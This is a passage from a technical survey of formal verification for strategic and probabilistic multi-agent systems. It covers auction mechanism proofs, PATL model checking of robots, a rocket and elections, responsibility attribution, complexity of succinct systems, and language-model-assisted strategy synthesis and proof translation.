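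The other obstacle is the size of the problem. The formulas for expected utility belong to vanilla PSL, a fragment that is easier to model-check than full PSL, but the known algorithm still needs exponential space. The formulas are also long because they contain a term for every combination of types, so ten bidders with ten possible values each produce ten billion terms. Mittelmann and colleagues reduce the verification of Bayesian mechanisms to PSL model checking but report no implementation. The 2024 talk still lists practical tools as future work.

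The full procedure is unnecessary when the designer knows which strategies to check, such as everybody being honest in the case of incentive compatibility. A program can then try every deterministic deviation for every type. For the first-price auction, this means filling in the table of Ann's three bids. Randomised deviations need no separate check, as in the two-door game. The general procedure is useful when the strategies are unknown, for example to decide whether an auction has any equilibrium in which the seller's expected revenue is at least 1.

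PSL's restriction to memoryless strategies also matters in a series of auctions, where bidders can learn about their rivals from earlier bids. The modeller can record the bids in the state, but this makes the system larger.

### Proofs for all sizes at once

A proof can cover any number of agents and infinitely many types. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) gave a machine-checked proof of Bayesian incentive compatibility for a family of mechanisms in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*. They wanted to give participants a reason to believe that reporting their preferences truthfully is in their interest. Parents in the school choice systems of Denver and New Orleans, for example, were told to rank schools in their true order of preference, but few trusted this advice. A computer can check a formal proof, so participants do not have to understand it.

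The mechanism they verified, due to Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, turns any algorithm that maps types to outcomes into an incentive-compatible mechanism. Suppose an algorithm perversely gives the item to the bidder with the lower reported value, with a coin toss for ties. A high Ann would get it with probability 1/4 if she were honest and 3/4 if she lied. The mechanism removes the temptation by choosing a report for her:

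1. It draws a second buyer's type from the prior and places it next to Ann's report in random order.
2. It draws two substitute reports from the prior.
3. It works out how much each substitute report would be worth to each buyer. For a high type, "low" is worth ¾ · 2 = 1.5 and "high" is worth ¼ · 2 = 0.5. For a low type, both are worth 0.
4. It matches buyers with substitute reports using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximises total value and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others.
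5. It gives the algorithm the substitute report matched with Ann, and charges her the VCG price.

If Ann's type is high and the substitutes are one "high" and one "low", she gets "low" for free when the second buyer is low. When the second buyer is also high, one of the two gets "low" and pays 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Overall, a high-type Ann has an expected payoff of 1 if she reports honestly and 0.875 if she reports a low type.

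The proof has two parts. First, VCG is strategyproof, so Ann gets the best substitute given the prices by reporting honestly. Second, the reports that reach the algorithm still follow the prior, because the two substitutes are drawn from it and Ann is equally likely to be in either position. The values in step 3 assume that the other reports follow the prior, so they are correct. The mechanism can use larger samples in the same way.

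Barthe and colleagues wrote the mechanism as a program in HOARe², a language that can relate two runs of the same program. The agent reports honestly in the first run and may report anything in the second, and the claim is that its utility is at least as high in the first. After they had added annotations, automatic solvers settled all but three of the proof obligations. They proved two of these by hand in the proof assistant Coq. They proved the third, that the substitute reports follow the prior, in another tool, EasyCrypt, by transforming the program step by step until only one draw from the prior was left. The result covers any number of agents, any set of types, any prior and any algorithm, but assumes that the mechanism can compute the expected values in step 3 exactly.

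The main objection to such proofs used to be the expert labour they require. Two projects, both called EconCSLib, show how far AI has reduced that labour. *EconCSLib* by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) describes a library for the proof assistant Lean with more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including results on the second-price auction, the VCG mechanism and Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. In the other *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) uses AI agents to translate whole research papers into Lean. By July 2026 the agents had translated twenty, including work on auctions for digital goods and advertising positions, without Garg writing a line of Lean. A paper takes about a week's quota of a 200-dollar-a-month subscription. The agents found no fatal mistakes in the papers, but they did find several unstated assumptions and some incorrect proofs of true theorems.

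People still have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, because proof assistants and model checkers take the statement as given. Either tool could refute the false claim that winners of a Dutch auction pay their full value, but neither would detect that a formula labelled "individual rationality" expresses something else. Garg uses one language model to translate each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics and another to compare the result with the paper, but both may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the Lean code. People have checked only a few of the statements so far. In the slower approach of Bei and colleagues, a researcher who knows the field specifies each concept and checks its formal definition, and the AI mainly helps with the proofs.

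## What has been verified in practice, and how large can the system be?

A model checker works on one finite system at a time, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover systems of every size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have used PRISM-games to check models from finance, computer security, communication networks, robot navigation and power control, all with agents who see the whole state. The first dedicated PATL tool for agents who see only part of the state appeared in May 2026, and its largest completed probabilistic check covers 66,855 states.

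### Reaching a goal without a crash

Many requirements combine reachability with safety: an agent must reach its goal before anything bad happens. In one PRISM-games case study, two robots move at the same time on a square grid. The query

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=?[¬crash U≤k goal₁]

gives the greatest probability with which the first robot can reach its goal within k steps without a crash, whatever the second robot does. He and Parker report a value of 0.81 on a grid of side 4 with k = 4, computed in 0.05 seconds. On a grid of side 12 with k = 12, where the robots have 144², or 20,736, possible pairs of positions, the value is 0.52 and the computation takes 3.9 seconds. A model of an investor in a futures market over 36 months took 722 seconds.

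Such checks can also uncover design faults. Parker cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that a randomised protocol for managing energy use has weaknesses when some participants behave selfishly. They showed that a simple incentive scheme reduces the problem. An analysis without strategic agents would have assumed that everyone follows the protocol and missed the weaknesses.

### A rocket that can switch off its engine

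Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, applied PATL to Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket that the Polish company SpaceForest is developing to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 km. At each time step the rocket can either continue or disengage its engine. A state records the time, velocity, position and orientation. It counts as "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned trajectory at that moment, for example within about 500 metres. The three formulas are

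1. ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥p F(good ∧ finish): the flight ends in a good state.
2. ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥p G(disengaged → good): whenever the engine is off, the state is good.
3. ⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥p G(finish → (good ∨ disengaged)): the flight ends in a good state or with the engine off.

The study tried p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives the highest of these for which each formula was true, first for a rocket that sees the whole state and then for one that reads its sensors only as whole numbers:

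| Time step | States | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,102 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | over 4 hours | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.9 / 0.5 |

Coarser sensors lower the guarantee, most clearly for the third formula. As the time step shrinks, the second formula with p = 0.5 goes from true to false, back to true, and then to false again. This verdict is unreliable because the time step is chosen by the modeller and is not a property of the rocket. The true value may be close to 0.5.

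Kurpiewski and colleagues also checked the formulas without probabilities, and all three were true at every time step. This looks inconsistent with the table, because if the weather counted as an opponent, an ATL guarantee would cover every possible flight and the rocket would achieve its goal with probability 1. The model without probabilities probably lets the rocket, its only agent, choose among the possible next states, so "true" means only that some possible flight goes well.

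If the rocket fully controlled its engine, it could satisfy the second formula with certainty by never disengaging the engine, and the third by disengaging it at once. Since some of the verdicts are "false", the engine in the model must sometimes stop or keep running regardless of the rocket's choice.

The study shows that one can build a PATL model from real flight data and check it on a desktop computer. It doesn't show that the rocket is safe, because with time steps below one second, the highest probability it confirms for ending the flight on course is 0.25, and none of the formulas covers where the rocket lands.

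### Voting before a deadline

PATL counts steps, but many requirements concern real time. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Timed ATL*, add clocks to the model and time intervals to the formulas. Their example is loosely based on Estonian elections. A voter registers for one of three ways of voting, each with its own voting period and its own risk that somebody coerces the voter into a different choice:

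| Way of voting | Voting period | Probability of voting as intended |
|---|---|---|
| by mail | time 1 to 7 | 0.9 |
| over the internet | time 6 to 9 | 0.6 |
| at a polling station | time 10 to 11 | 0.99 |

The formula ⟨⟨V₁⟩⟩≥0.8 F[0,8] v₁,₁ means that voter 1 can vote for candidate 1 within 8 time units with probability at least 0.8. The polling station is the safest option but opens too late, and the internet is too risky, so mail is the only remaining option.

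No existing tool handles clocks, chance and partial information together, so Jamroga and colleagues combine two. They first leave out the probabilities and use IMITATOR, a tool for systems with clocks, to list the voter's deterministic memoryless strategies that can meet the deadline. There are two, voting by mail and voting over the internet. They then use PRISM to compute the probability of success for one strategy at a time, stopping when one reaches the threshold.

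This second step has a flaw. PRISM computes the greatest probability over the remaining choices, which include the other agents' actions and the timing of every step. The logic requires the threshold to hold for all such choices, so checking "at least 0.8" needs the smallest probability. The published result therefore shows that the voter succeeds with probability 0.9 in the most favourable case. The formula might be false when checked with the smallest probability, because a strategy here fixes which action the voter takes but not when, and the voter could miss the voting period.

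The run times still indicate the scale. The program took 1.2 seconds with one voter and one candidate, and 8,107 seconds with four voters and five candidates. With six voters, it took 7,177 seconds for one candidate and ran out of memory for two. Adding voters increases the time and memory needed more than adding candidates does, because each voter is a new component whose steps can come in any order relative to everyone else's.

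### Voters, coercers and bulletin boards

Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026) present PSTV, which they believe is the first general tool for PATL with partial information. It extends STV, their group's model checker for ATL. The rocket study had already used a probabilistic extension of STV. The user describes each agent as a separate module, and PSTV combines them into one model and displays it on a web page. It looks for deterministic memoryless strategies that work from every state the coalition cannot rule out. Formulas may include knowledge and entropy operators but cannot nest strategic operators.

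Secrecy is one of the intended uses. The formula ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≤0.5 F learns means that the voter can keep the probability of a coercer ever finding out the vote at or below 0.5, where "learns" is true once the coercer has found it out.

The first benchmark is a simple election with two candidates. Each vote goes to candidate 1 with probability 0.3 and to candidate 2 with probability 0.7. The voter then decides whether to share the vote with the coercer, who punishes the voter with probability 0.3. The two formulas are

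- ⟨⟨v₁⟩⟩G(finish₁ → (vote₁,₂ ∧ ¬punished₁)),
- ⟨⟨v₁⟩⟩≥0.4 G(finish₁ → (vote₁,₂ ∧ ¬punished₁)).

The ATL formula means that voter 1 can ensure that they finish only with a vote for candidate 2 and no punishment. It is false, since the vote may go to candidate 1 and the coercer may punish the voter. The PATL formula is true, because the vote goes to candidate 2 with probability 0.7 and the voter escapes punishment with probability 0.7, so both happen with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

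The voter does not affect this result, because the only decision, whether to share the vote, changes neither probability. The formula would still be true with the empty coalition in place of the voter. The benchmark measures the software's speed, but it is a poor example of strategic ability.

| Voters | States | ATL check (seconds) | PATL check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
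| 2 | 133 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1,071 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 8,461 | 4.90 | 84.12 |
| 5 | 66,855 | 81.52 | 527.63 |

With six voters, the tool did not finish building the model within the three-hour limit, on a server with 991 GB of memory.

The second benchmark is a model of vVote, a published voting system that lets voters check on a public web page, the bulletin board, how the system recorded their votes. The formula is

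⟨⟨v₁⟩⟩≥0.9 G((end₁ ∧ voted₁) → H≤1{recorded₁, recorded₂, recorded₃}).

It means that, with probability at least 0.9, voter 1 can keep their own uncertainty about the recorded vote to at most 1 bit after voting for candidate 1. If exactly one of the three records is correct, complete ignorance would be about 1.58 bits, so the requirement is fairly weak.

The formula is true with one voter and with two. Its ATL version is false, probably because the model includes errors in retrieving records from the board. With two voters, the model has 39,028 states, and checking took 192 seconds for PATL and about one second for ATL. With three voters, the model has 1,717,232 states. The ATL check took 80 seconds, and the PATL check did not finish within three hours.

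### Who is responsible for a crash?

Verification normally concerns what agents can achieve. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use the same kind of game to divide responsibility for an outcome after the agents have chosen their strategies.

Two cars approach a snowy junction and crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. Suppose neither brakes, so they certainly crash. An agent is responsible for an outcome if some group of other agents has strategies that don't guarantee the outcome alone but do when combined with the agent's strategy. Both cars are responsible for the crash, because their strategies together guarantee it, but neither car's strategy does so alone, since the other car might brake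 and stop.

To measure the degree of responsibility, Mu and Najib define v(A) as the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside A could achieve while the members of A keep to their chosen strategies:

| Cars that keep to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| car 1 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, a standard way of sharing a total among players. Here it is the average increase in the probability of a crash when a car commits to not braking, taken over the two orders in which the cars can commit. Car 1 raises the probability by 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it commits first and by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it commits second, so its degree is 0.64. For car 2, the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk. If both cars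 brake and still crash, both degrees are 0.

Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. This fits the idea that responsibility depends on what an agent could have prevented. It also means that if a car doesn't brake, having better brakes makes it more responsible. If car 1 had perfect brakes, its degree of responsibility would rise to 0.8 and car 2's would fall to 0.2.

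The logic PATL-SR adds an operator for these degrees. The formula ⟨{1,2}⟩D≥0.6[bCR₁(σ, X crash)] means that car 1's degree of responsibility for a crash in the next step is at least 0.6 under the strategies σ. The formula is true if neither car brakes. The brackets only specify which agents share the responsibility. They do not express an ability, since σ is already fixed. As printed, the operator's definition subtracts the wrong term and omits a factorial sign. This gives both cars a degree of 0, so one has to use the earlier definition. Mu and Najib prove that model checking is in PSPACE but report no run times.

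They also study agents who subtract a penalty for responsibility from their payoffs. Their worked example gives an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625, but it wrongly sets the probability of a crash to 0 when neither car brakes. With the correct probabilities and the same payoffs, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. The penalty in the example is 10 times the degree of responsibility, and car 2 would start braking only if the factor exceeded 24.

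### Why the models stay small

In the simple election, each extra voter multiplies the number of states by about eight. At that rate, ten voters would produce more than two billion states. This growth, called state explosion, occurs because a combined state records the situation of every component, so the numbers of possibilities multiply.

Modelling languages hide the problem, because even a short description can produce a huge number of states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, measure the difficulty relative to the length of such a description. Their results concern systems without chance and agents who have partial information and no memory:

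| Logic | Complexity, given a list of all states | Complexity, given compact rules |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Coalition Logic, objective ability | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Coalition Logic, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

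P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all". The complexity increases partly because the size of strategies can be exponential in the length of the description. Coalition Logic with objective ability is easier because only the coalition's next action in the current state matters.

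The two entries for ATL and ATL* with compact rules replace the NEXP-completeness result of 2015, because He and colleagues found errors in both halves of its proof. The 2015 hardness argument used a formula about only the next step, and such formulas need at most polynomial space. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol assisted with the new proofs.

The lower bounds for ATL carry over to PATL with deterministic memoryless strategies, so no general algorithm can avoid the explosion in the worst case. Many real systems, though, have structure that a program can exploit. Counter abstraction, for example, stores how many identical components are in each situation rather than tracking each one separately. Ten identical voters, each in one of eight possible situations, have about 1.07 billion combined states but only 19,448 different counts. Parker says that progress with such methods has been limited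 in probabilistic model checking.

### Neural networks and language models

Cars and aircraft increasingly use neural networks to perceive their surroundings. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore define neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games, in which the environment may have a continuous state, such as the exact positions of two aircraft. Each agent uses a neural network to classify the situation into one of finitely many percepts, such as "near" or "far", and chooses its actions based on the percept. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) develops algorithms for two such agents with opposed goals. One algorithm improves the players' strategies in turn, which avoids solving a complete matrix game in every round.

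Because the network is part of the model, the analysis accounts for its mistakes. If it classifies a car 20 metres away as "far", the agent acts as if the car were far away. But the network's input in the model is the state itself, while rain and glare also affect a real camera's images. The analysis covers these only if the modeller includes them in the state. The framework uses neural networks for perception but not for choosing actions. Parker suggests also verifying controllers that agents have learned through reinforcement learning, which would require better methods for continuous state spaces.

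A language model can also help with the search for a strategy. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), Aruta, Malvone and colleagues do this for NatATL, the version of natural-strategy logic without probabilities. The slow part of checking NatATL is trying out all the short lists of rules that could serve as strategies. Their program proceeds as follows:

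1. The open-weight language model Qwen3-32B reads the game, the goal and the limit on the strategy's size, and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition.
2. The model checker VITAMIN tests whether the strategy is within the limit and achieves the goal against every behaviour of the opponents.
3. If the test fails although an unrestricted ATL strategy exists, the language model gets an explanation of the failure and one more attempt.

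The program accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has confirmed it, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false "yes". The outcome was correct in 92% of 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in 72 it found no strategy although an unrestricted one existed. The total excludes 51 cases whose output was unusable, mostly because it exceeded the length limit. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 89%.

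A failure to find a strategy proves little, because some of the 72 cases may have none within the size limit, in which case the language model was right. An exhaustive search would settle this, but the existing tool timed out at 14 states. The new program handled 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. It is much slower on very small games, taking about 70 seconds with 6 states, while the exhaustive tool takes less than one.

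The same division of work should suit PATL with deterministic memoryless strategies, since finding a strategy is the hard part there too.

### Where the probabilities come from

A verification result for a real system can be no more accurate than the transition probabilities in the model. In the election examples, these probabilities were chosen for illustration, while in the rocket study they were estimated from counts. If the rocket took action a in state s 100 times and reached state s′ in 30 of them, the transition has probability 0.3 in the model. The data come from test flights and from SpaceForest's simulator, which draws weather conditions from historical records.

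Estimating a probability by counting outcomes takes many observations. If the true probability is 0.5, 100 observations typically give an estimate within about 0.1 of it, but getting within 0.01 takes nearly 10,000, which is more rockets than a company can launch. A simulator can produce as many flights as needed, but the estimate will still include any error in the simulator.

Small errors add up over many steps. He and Parker recomputed the robot example on the assumption that each transition probability may be off by 0.01:

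| Grid side and number of steps | Value with exact probabilities | Value with uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Each step lowers the value by 1% to 2%. On the largest grid, the formula ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩≥0.5 (¬crash U≤12 goal₁) is true when the probabilities are exact, but when they are uncertain the robot can no longer guarantee 0.5. The robust computation took less than twice as long, so it is a practical precaution.

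Wrong probabilities in a model can lead to a poor strategy as well as a wrong verdict. Suppose that the right door in the two-door game gives way with probability 0.6, not 0.4 as the guard believes. The best possible guarantee of a safe night is then about 0.657, so ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in is false. A guard who follows the computed strategy and covers the left door with probability 2/3 guarantees only 0.6, because an intruder who tries the right door gets in with probability 2/3 · 0.6 = 0.4.

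Intervals around the probabilities help only if the model has the right structure. In the simple election, the coercer punishes voters with probability 0.3 whether or not they share their votes, although a real coercer would presumably react to what they reveal. If the coercer instead punishes everyone who does not prove a vote for candidate 1, the probability of voting for candidate 2 without punishment falls from 0.49 to 0.
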